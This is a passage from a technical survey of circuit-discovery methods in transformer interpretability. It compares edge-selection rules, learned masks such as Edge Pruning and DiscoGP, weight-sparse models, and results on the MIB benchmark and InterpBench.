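A circuit has to connect the input to the output, so a ranking of edges isn't enough to define one. Researchers use several rules to turn a ranking into a circuit, and these can produce different circuits from the same scores. All the rules treat an edge's score as fixed, regardless of which other edges are in the circuit. Learning a mask avoids this assumption by training on-off gates for all the edges at once. This often produces smaller circuits that match the model's output better, but it usually takes much more compute and can produce circuits that the model doesn't use.

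### One set of scores, four circuits

Suppose a network has an input, two components A and B, and an output. As in a transformer, each node has an edge to every later one, which makes six edges. Their absolute scores are

- input → A: 1
- input → B: 6
- A → B: 10
- A → output: 8
- B → output: 2
- input → output: 5.

We want a circuit with three edges.

| Selection rule | Edges selected | Left after removing dead ends | Total score left |
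|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | A → B, A → output, input → B | Nothing | 0 |
| Greedy growth from the output | A → output, input → output, B → output | input → output | 5 |
| Longest path through the top edge | input → A, A → B, B → output | All three | 13 |
| Integer linear programming | input → output, input → A, A → output | All three | 14 |

Top-k selection keeps the highest-scoring edges without checking whether they connect. In this example, A gets no input and B has no edge to the output, so no path runs from input to output. Under patching, a component whose incoming edges are all corrupted produces its corrupted output, so keeping its outgoing edges has the same effect as cutting them. We can therefore remove such dead ends without changing the behaviour, but here that removes every edge we kept.

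Greedy growth, which Hanna and colleagues used, starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge into a node it has already reached. Every edge it selects is therefore on a path to the output, but that path may not start at the input. Here the three edges it selects all go directly into the output, and only one of them starts at the input.

He and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a complete path for each high-scoring edge. Of the paths through that edge, they choose the "longest", meaning the one with the largest total score. Finding the longest path is hard in general, but a computation graph has no loops, so the search takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The result always works as a subnetwork, though its size is harder to control, since a single starting edge can bring in many others. Absolute scores are never negative, so among paths that share an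 edge, the rule also tends to choose the one that passes through more components. This matters less in a layered network of neurons, where most paths have similar lengths, than in a transformer.

Integer linear programming looks for the best connected set directly. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, let xₑ be 1 if the circuit contains edge e and 0 otherwise, and let aₑ be the edge's score. A solver then maximises

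Σ aₑxₑ

subject to these constraints:

- The circuit has at most k edges.
- It contains the input, the output, and both ends of every selected edge.
- Every node in it except the input has a selected incoming edge.
- Every node in it except the output has a selected outgoing edge.

In the example, this rule accepts input → A, the lowest-scoring edge of all, because A → output needs it.

### Signs, stable signs and the gains from better selection

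Whether to rank edges by signed or absolute score depends on what the circuit is for. Positive scores mark edges that support the right answer, so signed ranking favours performance, while absolute ranking favours a match with the full model. The MIB benchmark measures both goals across a range of circuit sizes. It measures performance by the area under the faithfulness curve, and the match with the full model by the area between that curve and 1, which grows with departures in either direction.

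Nikankin and colleagues found that ranking edges by absolute score can select too many negative edges, which makes the circuit less faithful. They therefore reserve a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges. For a 100-edge circuit with a ratio of 0.6, they first select the 60 edges with the highest positive scores, then add the 40 remaining edges with the largest absolute scores.

Some signs are themselves unreliable. When Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the IOI data, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 Small with a non-negligible average score were positive in some samples and negative in others. They therefore used bootstrapping, which draws new datasets from the original one with replacement. They scored every edge on ten such datasets and kept it only if the interval

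mean ± 1.96 × (standard deviation / √10)

lay wholly on one side of a threshold. This test is more lenient than it looks. The standard deviation across bootstrap datasets already estimates how much the score would vary with new data, so dividing by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow. An edge with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 passes a threshold of zero, although its sign is quite uncertain.

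The table compares greedy selection with a new method, the combination that did best on validation data for each measure. The new method uses integer programming, with a reserved share of positive edges for distance from the model and with bootstrapping for performance.

| Task | Model | Distance, greedy (lower is better) | Distance, new | Performance, greedy (higher is better) | Performance, new |
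|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Gemma-2 2B | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Easy science questions | Gemma-2 2B | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

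Each combination improved four results out of six, mostly by a few percent. Nikankin and colleagues call the gains in faithfulness from integer programming modest, and the solver becomes slow on larger models. In early experiments, its circuits had much higher total scores than those from greedy selection but weren't much more faithful. The scores themselves therefore seem to limit faithfulness, and a better way of adding them up can't fix that.

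### Searching for the smallest faithful circuit

All these rules need a size k. Instead of guessing k, we can set a minimum faithfulness, say 85%, and look for the smallest k that reaches it. A binary search halves the range of candidate sizes with each test, so it takes about 15 tests for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small.

The search ends at a size where k edges are enough and k − 1 are not. The last edge added is then essential, but other edges may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. In the earlier XOR network, {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ breaks it, even though v₁ alone is enough. As this circuit grows, it is faithful with one component, unfaithful with two, and faithful again with three, so a search that tests two will return at least three.

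More tests give stronger guarantees. Hadad and colleagues consider a search that deletes one component at a time until deleting any remaining component would make the circuit unfaithful, though deleting several together may still leave it faithful. The number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components, which is around a billion for the edges of GPT-2 Small. A single pass is enough if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Deleting any group of components from the result would then make it unfaithful too. Ordinary tests aren't monotonic, because adding a head that works against the right answer can lower faithfulness.

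A monotonic test also makes it possible to find the smallest circuit. Call a set of components a blocking set if removing it from the network breaks the behaviour. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest selection that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. Suppose component c is essential and either a or b must accompany it. The minimal blocking sets are {c} and {a, b}, so the smallest circuits are {c, a} and {c, b}. Hadad and colleagues list blocking sets of up to three components, which gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. In small image networks, deleting components one at a time sometimes produced a circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no smaller one exists. Even listing the blocking sets of size two would be a huge job in GPT-2 Small, because it has about 528 million pairs of edges.

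Complexity theory suggests that no shortcut will avoid this computation in general. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, for networks of ordinary neurons, deciding whether any circuit of at most a given size reproduces the network's output on just one input is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The problem is harder still when the circuit must match the network on all possible inputs, and it remains hard when the network is shallow. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

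Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input, by contrast, takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding such circuits, which would explain why its circuits often look sensible but contain unnecessary parts. We don't yet know whether an efficient algorithm can always find a circuit, of any size, that would stop working if we removed any neuron or group of neurons.

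These results describe the worst case. A trained network might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Existing solvers handle many large NP-complete problems well in practice, and Hadad and colleagues use such a solver to combine their blocking sets.

### Why separate scores can't show redundancy

Two edges that back each other up can both score zero when we cut them one at a time. Two edges that do nothing also score zero. No selection rule based on these scores, whether top-k or integer programming, can then keep one of the backups and discard the useless pair, because all four edges have the same score.

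One solution is to ablate groups of edges. Adolfi and colleagues show that checking a small group for redundancy is feasible even in a large network. With ten suspected backups, there are 1,024 combinations to test, but we first need a reason to suspect those ten edges.

Learned masks do something similar without a list of suspects. Give the two backup edges gates a and b, where 1 is open and 0 is closed, and train the gates to minimise

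loss = (1 − a)(1 − b) + 0.1(a + b)

The first term is the damage to the behaviour, and the second adds 0.1 for each open gate. The loss is 0.2 with both gates open, 0.1 with one open and 1 with neither open.

At first, closing either gate slightly does no damage, as the separate scores would suggest, so the penalty begins to close both. As b closes, however, a becomes more important. Suppose a has reached 0.91 and b 0.89. Closing a further would do damage at a rate of 1 − b = 0.11 and reduce the penalty at a rate of only 0.1, so training reopens a. Closing b does damage at a rate of only 1 − a = 0.09, so b continues to close. Training ends with a open and b closed. If the behaviour needed both edges, training would keep both.

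The circuit is then the right size, but it omits the backup edge, and a tiny difference between the gates determines which edge is omitted. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks on GPT-2 Small from 12 random starting points. The IOI circuits were about equally faithful, but any two shared only about 52–64% of the edges that appeared in at least one of them.

### Training a gate for every edge

Subnetwork probing, from 2021, is an early version of this approach. Researchers looking for circuits have used it with one gate per node, so it can't remove an edge between two nodes it keeps. Bhaskar and colleagues left it out of their comparisons because they considered it much worse than ACDC. The 2023 results described earlier showed a smaller gap between the two methods.

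Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' method, gives each edge a gate z that blends its clean and corrupted values:

value delivered = ze + (1 − z)e′

With all gates open, the derivative of a metric with respect to z is (e − e′) · d, which is the EAP score with its sign reversed. The difference is that Edge Pruning recomputes the slope at each of 3,000 training steps, while other gates are opening and closing. The model's weights stay fixed, and the gates minimise

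KL divergence from the full model + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

where s is the share of edges removed and t is a target that rises during training. Training also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to keep s close to the target. Random noise and clipping push most gates towards exactly 0 or 1, and a cutoff settles the rest. Bhaskar and colleagues found it hard to remove enough edges this way, so they added a second gate for each node that can close all of its outgoing edges together.

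The method needs a lot of memory. Each receiver gets a different mixture, so the model has to store every component's output separately instead of keeping only their sum.

On a version of IOI with 30 sentence patterns, Bhaskar and colleagues compared circuits with 96.6% of the edges removed.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
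| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning, of the three methods, found a circuit that did better than guessing. Another of its circuits was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 2.65 times as many edges. Edge Pruning was also faster than EAP with 100,000 examples, but this advantage means little, because EAP did slightly better with 200 examples than with 100,000 and took only 21 seconds. The comparison did not include EAP-IG. On simpler tasks, such as IOI with a single sentence pattern, all three methods performed similarly until they had removed most of the edges.

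Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True". A circuit with 1,041 edges got 79.25% right, compared with 82% for the full model, and the two gave the same answer 90% of the time. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

### Masks on weights, and noise instead of corrupted inputs

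Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, train gates on edges and on individual weights together. They call the result a sheaf and the method DiscoGP. Its loss has three parts:

- fidelity, which is low if the circuit gives the full model's answer
- completeness, which is low if the rest of the network, without the circuit, can only guess
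- sparsity, which is low if few gates are open.

The completeness term penalizes leaving backup routes out of the circuit. If one is left out, the rest of the network can still produce the answer, so the loss stays high until the circuit includes it.

A closed gate replaces a value with zero. Yu and colleagues object to using corrupted or average values instead because these retain too much information about the task. They report that on IOI, the clean and corrupted values have an average cosine similarity of 0.996. That isn't strong evidence, since matched sentences should produce similar activations even if the small part that matters, which distinguishes "Mary" from "John", is gone.

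The table gives the accuracy of circuits in GPT-2 Small with everything outside them set to zero. In the agreement task, the model chooses between a singular and a plural noun after a word such as "this" followed by an adjective.

| Method | IOI | Agreement | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 51.6% | 82.4% | 1.0% |
| EAP | 58.3% | 83.5% | 0.9% |
| Edge Pruning | 100% | 50.3% | 90.4% |
| Weight gates alone | 98.4% | 94.7% | 91.8% |
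| DiscoGP | 100% | 95.5% | 93.1% |

DiscoGP did best while keeping 2–6% of the edges and 0.5–3% of the weights. But learned masks aren't always better than scores. EAP was more accurate than Edge Pruning on five of six agreement tasks, though it usually kept more edges. Testing with zero ablation may also put EAP at a disadvantage, for the reason given earlier.

The factual recall figures come from the same examples that Yu and colleagues used to train the masks. Training adjusts a separate gate for each of millions of weights, so it may select weights that happen to give the right answers when the rest are removed, rather than the ones the model uses to recall facts.

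Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, avoid choosing a corrupted input. Their gates mix each activation h with random noise:

value delivered = λh + (1 − λ) × noise

The noise has the same mean and variance as the component's activations across a batch of examples. Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty, weighted by β, on how much information gets through the gates. This follows the information bottleneck principle of keeping as little information as possible while still predicting the output. Bian and colleagues report smaller and more faithful circuits than earlier methods on IOI and Greater-Than. The choice of inputs still matters. If the next word should be a name in every sentence in the batch, the mean of the noise can carry that information, so a component that only signals that a name comes next will look unnecessary.

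### Filtering with scores first

Since most edges have no effect, a quick score can remove many of them before mask training. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) ran EAP with a lenient cutoff, then applied Edge Pruning to the remaining edges. The table shows the results on IOI in GPT-2 Small, with about 94% of the edges removed.

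| Method | Time | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 seconds | 3.13 | Not reported |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 seconds | 3.48 | 0.190 |
| Hybrid | 1,579 seconds | 3.42 | 0.188 |

Gu and colleagues report that the hybrid takes 46% less time. It also kept four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. EAP alone gives these heads low individual scores and drops some of them when it removes many edges. The hybrid's lenient cutoff keeps them for the stage that judges edges jointly.

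The filter could still remove both members of a backup pair if each scores close to zero, and mask training can't restore them. Gu and colleagues tested the filter on only one task and one model and did not tune the cutoff, so it isn't clear how much one can safely filter out.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to change the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has few connections, which should discourage the model from spreading one computation over many components.

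To find circuits, they trained a gate for each node. A node is a single neuron, attention channel, or connection to one coordinate of the residual stream. A closed gate replaces the node's activation with its average over the training data. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right token. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

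One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second neuron's output to copy its type.

Two checks support the claim that the model works this way. First, ablating the circuits while leaving everything else intact severely damaged performance. Second, Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a failure in the unpruned model. This circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The unpruned model did fail on long lists.

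These models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best ordinary models.

### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

A 2026 replication cast doubt on the pruning method. The researcher trained weight-sparse models on short stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four results suggested that they were unfaithful.

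- **A nonsense task.** Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that completes a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have assembled it from parts that serve other purposes.
- **A missing attention pattern.** In the full model, a head attends strongly to the name when choosing a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes are active almost only on names.
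- **Nodes with new roles.** One node in a pruned circuit distinguishes questions from statements. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence doesn't show whether the sentence is a question.
- **Different behaviour on new inputs.** One task calls for the pronoun that matches the first of two names. In the pruning examples, the names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on average, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none.

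Normalisation may be one cause. A pruned circuit may write only a weak signal for the right answer, but the final normalisation step scales it up because most of the other signals are gone. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model made the circuits larger. It also improved their behaviour on new inputs in one model but worsened it in another, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

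The replication also differs from the original in using zero ablation, which was chosen because it gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that using average values instead of zeros might have given more faithful ones. The results are therefore stronger evidence against choosing circuits by size and task loss alone than against the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. For example, size and task loss can't reveal the failure on long lists, because it concerns the full model on inputs outside the original task.

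In the discussion that followed, one reader replied that finding a working circuit by searching through random parts doesn't show that a purpose-built circuit is uninformative. That is true, but we can't tell from low loss alone which kind we have found. Another reader had seen similar problems when pruning large graphs. Cutting everything outside the circuit at once lets the search find cuts whose errors cancel. The reader suggested using random or adversarial ablations instead, as SPD and VPD do. An adversarial search should make the same cuts for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual examples.

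## Which scores find faithful circuits in language models?

Most comparisons so far come from researchers testing their own methods, each with different tasks, circuit sizes and ablations. MIB, a benchmark that Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, runs the main methods on the same tests. Activation-based edge scores do best on it. EAP-IG ranks first on average, but plain EAP is close behind when the aim is to match the full model. Neither the benchmark nor the 2025 contest built on it includes a plain weight or weight-gradient score.

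### Models, tasks and corrupted inputs

The benchmark covers GPT-2 Small and three newer models: Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are

- IOI
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions that the prompt itself answers, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?"
- school science questions, in an easy and a challenging set.

The comparison includes a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the task's examples correctly. The main results cover 11 model-task pairs.

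Each example has a fixed corrupted input with a different correct answer, and the metric is the logit difference between the two answers. The benchmark patches every edge outside the circuit and measures faithfulness on the earlier scale, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

### Two measures from one curve

MIB tests each method on ten circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, rather than on a single circuit, and plots faithfulness against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best.

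Here are two invented curves, with fewer sizes to keep the sums short.

| Share of edges kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1 |

We find each area by multiplying the width of each interval by the average height across it:

- CPR of A = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.93
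- CPR of B = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.23
- CMD of A = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0 + 0 = 0.07
- CMD of B = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.33

B has the better CPR because its circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. CMD measures faithfulness in the sense used here, which is how closely a circuit behaves like the full model, and A does better on it.

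Both measures give little weight to small circuits. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, and only 2% of it lies below 2%, the size Hanna and colleagues aimed for. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 2% and 1 from 5% upwards, its CMD would still be about 0.03, as good as EAP-IG's on IOI in GPT-2 Small. A method can therefore have a low CMD without finding good small circuits.

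### The ranking

The table shows CMD for the main methods. It gives an average over all 11 pairs only for methods with results on every pair.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
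| Node attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |

EAP-IG leads EAP in the last column, but EAP would be slightly ahead without one pair, IOI in Qwen. Blending activations gives the best results on several pairs but does badly on science questions in Llama, where its CMD on the challenging set is 0.37, compared with 0.18 for EAP.

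The difference between EAP and EAP-IG is much clearer on CPR, where EAP-IG with blended inputs scores higher on all 11 pairs and averages 1.56 against 0.93. For any one set of circuits, CPR can't differ from 1 by more than CMD, but on IOI in Gemma, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04, so the two measures must come from different circuits. The circuits for CPR probably use signed scores and those for CMD absolute ones. If so, a wrong sign does more harm on CPR, because it moves a helpful edge from the top of the ranking to the bottom. EAP uses the slope at the clean input, which can have the wrong sign for the full change. This may be why averaging slopes, as EAP-IG does, helps more on CPR.

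Exact patching is the best method on IOI in GPT-2 Small and one of the worst in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples, because patching every edge takes so long. They also point out that exact scores, like estimated ones, ignore interactions between edges.

Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) trains a mask over all the edges together, so it should handle such interactions better. It matches EAP-IG on IOI but not on the multiple-choice questions, and it needs too much memory for the larger models. The earlier results, in which Edge Pruning clearly beat EAP, seem to conflict with this, but they came from circuits with 96.6% of the edges removed, a size range that contributes little to CMD, and from a different kind of mask.

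#### Following the largest contributions

Information flow routes, which Ferrando and Voita proposed in 2024, score an edge by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's whole input. If one head's output makes up most of a later head's input, the edge between them scores highly. The method needs only clean inputs and one forward pass. It doesn't compare inputs or measure how sensitive the metric is to the receiver, so a large contribution can score highly even if it is irrelevant to the answer.

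This score usually does better than choosing edges at random, but far worse than EAP. On three of the 11 pairs it does worse than random, including IOI in Llama (0.83 compared with 0.74 for random edges). Knowing how much signal an edge delivers is evidently not enough to find a faithful circuit.

### How ablation and grain change the order

EAP can estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its corrupted value, its average, or a value trained to harm the model's performance as little as possible (an optimal ablation). On IOI in GPT-2 Small, EAP's CMD is 0.03 with corrupted values, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimal ablations. With averages, EAP does worse than node attribution patching with integrated gradients, which it otherwise beats easily.

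Much of this result comes from the test itself, because MIB always cuts edges by replacing their values with corrupted ones. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this result, and that corrupted values isolate the distinction the task is about. Seth and colleagues warn that using a different ablation in the test can reverse the ranking of methods. The results above therefore rank the methods only under patching.

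Grain matters because MIB has to compare circuits made of nodes with circuits made of edges. It counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. In GPT-2 Small, a head in the first layer has

11 × 12 × 3 + 12 + 1 = 409

outgoing edges: three to each of the 12 heads in each of 11 later layers, one to each MLP layer and one to the output. That is 1.3% of the graph, so this one head is already too big for a 1% circuit. A head in the last layer has only two outgoing edges. Node-level circuits therefore can't be as sparse as edge-level ones, which probably accounts for most of their poor CMD.

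The ranking of methods changes on CPR. On multiple-choice questions, node attribution patching with integrated gradients scores 1.87 in Llama, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG. It is also slightly ahead in Gemma, 1.71 to 1.64.

For circuits made of neurons, MIB measures size by counting a fraction of each edge. A "neuron" here is one coordinate of any component's vector. If a circuit keeps 77 of the 768 coordinates that a component writes, MIB counts about a tenth of each of that component's outgoing edges. The sizes of neuron-level and edge-level circuits can then be compared, though the count gives every coordinate equal weight.

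### What the 2025 contest added

MIB became a shared task at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop, where teams submit circuits for a hidden test set. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams in the circuit track. The leaderboard was still open to new entries in November 2025.

In *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. They also used EAP-IG scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning's gates, which they then trained for 1,000 steps. Their final entry averaged all four sets of scores. The table compares these methods with EAP-IG on the hidden test set.

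| Method | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 Small | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three EAP methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Combining the methods raised average CPR by 15%, mostly through IOI in GPT-2 Small, but did not make the circuits more faithful. On CMD, the combined method was slightly worse than EAP-IG on both IOI model-task pairs and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, for which the hidden test set has only 50 examples. The team also tuned the mask training separately for each model-task pair to do well on CPR and CMD, so some of the gain may come from that tuning rather than from combining the methods.

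The second team, Nikankin and colleagues, improved how edges are selected from the scores. Their entry had a good CMD for most model-task pairs but did worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama (0.45 versus 0.14). The third entry, from Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output instead of edges. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 in Qwen.

Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, since the best method depends on the measure. They did not compare running times. On some pairs of task and model, their tables slightly overstate how well the entries do against EAP-IG, because the EAP-IG scores match those from the public test set while the entries' scores come from the hidden one. For example, they list a CPR of 1.85 for EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 Small, whereas Mondorf and colleagues list 1.89 on the hidden set.

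### Models with known circuits

CMD shows whether a circuit behaves like the model, but not whether it contains the right edges. InterpBench, a collection of transformers with known circuits, lets researchers check the edges too. InterpBench starts with a program written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into weights, and further training produces a new transformer with the same circuit but weights more like those of an ordinary model.

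MIB includes one model of this kind, trained to do IOI, and measures the area under the ROC curve over its edges. The ranking is quite different from the one above:

- EAP-IG, blending activations: 0.81
- EAP with average values: 0.78
- learned mask: 0.74
- EAP with corrupted values: 0.73
- EAP-IG, blending inputs: 0.71
- information flow routes: 0.71
- random edges: 0.44
- exact patching: 0.28.

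Exact patching does so badly that reversing its ranking would give a score of 0.72. Information flow routes tie with the method that does best on the language models. These results come from a single artificial model, but they show that a good CMD and a high overlap with the known circuit don't always go together.

#### Training a network to recognise circuits

With enough known circuits, we can train a network to predict which edges belong to a circuit. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) call this Graph Circuit Learning in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* Their graph neural network takes a transformer's clean and corrupted activations and the gradients from the clean run. EAP uses the same inputs, but the graph neural network learns how to combine them from the training circuits, then scores the edges of a new model and task.

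It can also pass information between connected edges. The reason for doing this is that two edges into the same receiver can interact. If patching them changes the receiver's input by Δ₁ and Δ₂, then for small changes

(effect of patching both) − (sum of the separate effects) ≈ Δ₁ᵀ Q Δ₂

where Q contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to the receiver's input. Recall the two backup edges with the metric a + b − ab. Their mixed second derivative is −1 and each change is −1, so the interaction is −1, the entire effect of cutting both. For the metric ab, where both edges are necessary, it is +1. This term separates two cases that EAP-IG scores identically. The network doesn't receive Q, however, so it has to infer interactions from the activations and gradients.

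Tan and colleagues added eight models to InterpBench, used 25 cases to choose and train the network, and held back 16 for testing. The median area under the curve was 0.946. It fell to 0.926 when edges could not exchange information, so most of the network's performance comes from learning from each edge's own features.

PGExplainer, a simpler method originally built to explain graph neural networks, did about as well, with a median of 0.950. It scores each edge with a small network that takes features of the transformer's weights as input. Training adjusts this network until the highest-scoring edges preserve the model's clean output, and requires no labelled circuits. PGExplainer is the closest method to a weight score in these tests, but it learns from the model's behaviour on the task, whereas a plain weight score uses only the size of the weights.

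Tan and colleagues don't claim to have found the best method. Their approach needs correct circuits to learn from, and there is no established way to obtain these for ordinary language models. Nobody has tested whether a network trained on small compiled programs can recognise circuits in Llama.

### Ranking heads by their weight gradients

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, use weight gradients and need no corrupted inputs to find a circuit. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), ranks whole attention heads and MLP matrices instead of edges. It has three steps:

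1. Take 100 examples of a task and write five paraphrases of each. Compute the gradient of the task metric with respect to the weights, and average it over the paraphrases of each example.
2. For the attention heads of one layer, stack the 100 averaged gradients and find the few perpendicular directions that account for 95% of their squared size. Do the same for each MLP layer.
3. Score each head as consistency × share. Consistency measures how far the gradients of different examples point the same way in that layer. Share measures how much of the directions from step 2 falls on that head's weights.

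Suppose a layer has two heads with one weight each, and every example has the gradient (4, 3). SCA then keeps one direction, (0.8, 0.6). The heads' shares are 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.6² = 0.36, and the consistency is 1, so the scores are 0.64 and 0.36. If half of the examples had the gradient (−4, −3) instead, the direction would be the same, but the consistency and both scores would be 0. Cancellation therefore affects SCA as well as averaged weight gradients.

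#### How SCA compares with EAP

To test a ranking, Zhang and Zhao's team corrupted the highest-ranked heads in GPT-2 Small and measured how quickly the behaviour disappeared, although one formula in the paper describes the reverse, restoring clean heads in a corrupted run. SCA did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG on nine of 12 tasks. On the other three, removing about 80% of the effect took 20–40 of SCA's top-ranked heads, compared with 5–15 of EAP-IG's.

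On IOI, the top ten heads from SCA and from EAP-IG all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Further down the list, SCA missed heads that detect the repeated name. Its average precision over the whole ranking was 0.694, compared with 0.86–0.89 for the EAP methods and about 0.18 for a random ranking. In Pythia-160M, SCA did about as well as EAP on six tasks and worse on several others.

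This is a weaker result than matching EAP on MIB would be. Corrupting the top heads tests whether the behaviour depends on them, but not whether they can produce it alone. The comparison also uses EAP to rank heads, by summing the absolute scores of each head's edges, which loses the advantage of choosing edges separately.

SCA still depends on a metric that compares a right answer with a wrong one, and on careful paraphrases that keep the same final word, repeat the important names equally often and avoid hinting at the answer. Using more paraphrases made little difference. On IOI, average precision stayed between 0.65 and 0.68 with two to 15 paraphrases.

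#### The plain weight gradient as a baseline

Two of the baselines are plain weight-gradient scores. "Magnitude" is the squared size of a head's gradient, averaged over examples, and "Direction" measures how consistent the gradient's direction is. Both did worse than SCA and the EAP methods on all 12 tasks in GPT-2 Small, and Direction was often no better than random.

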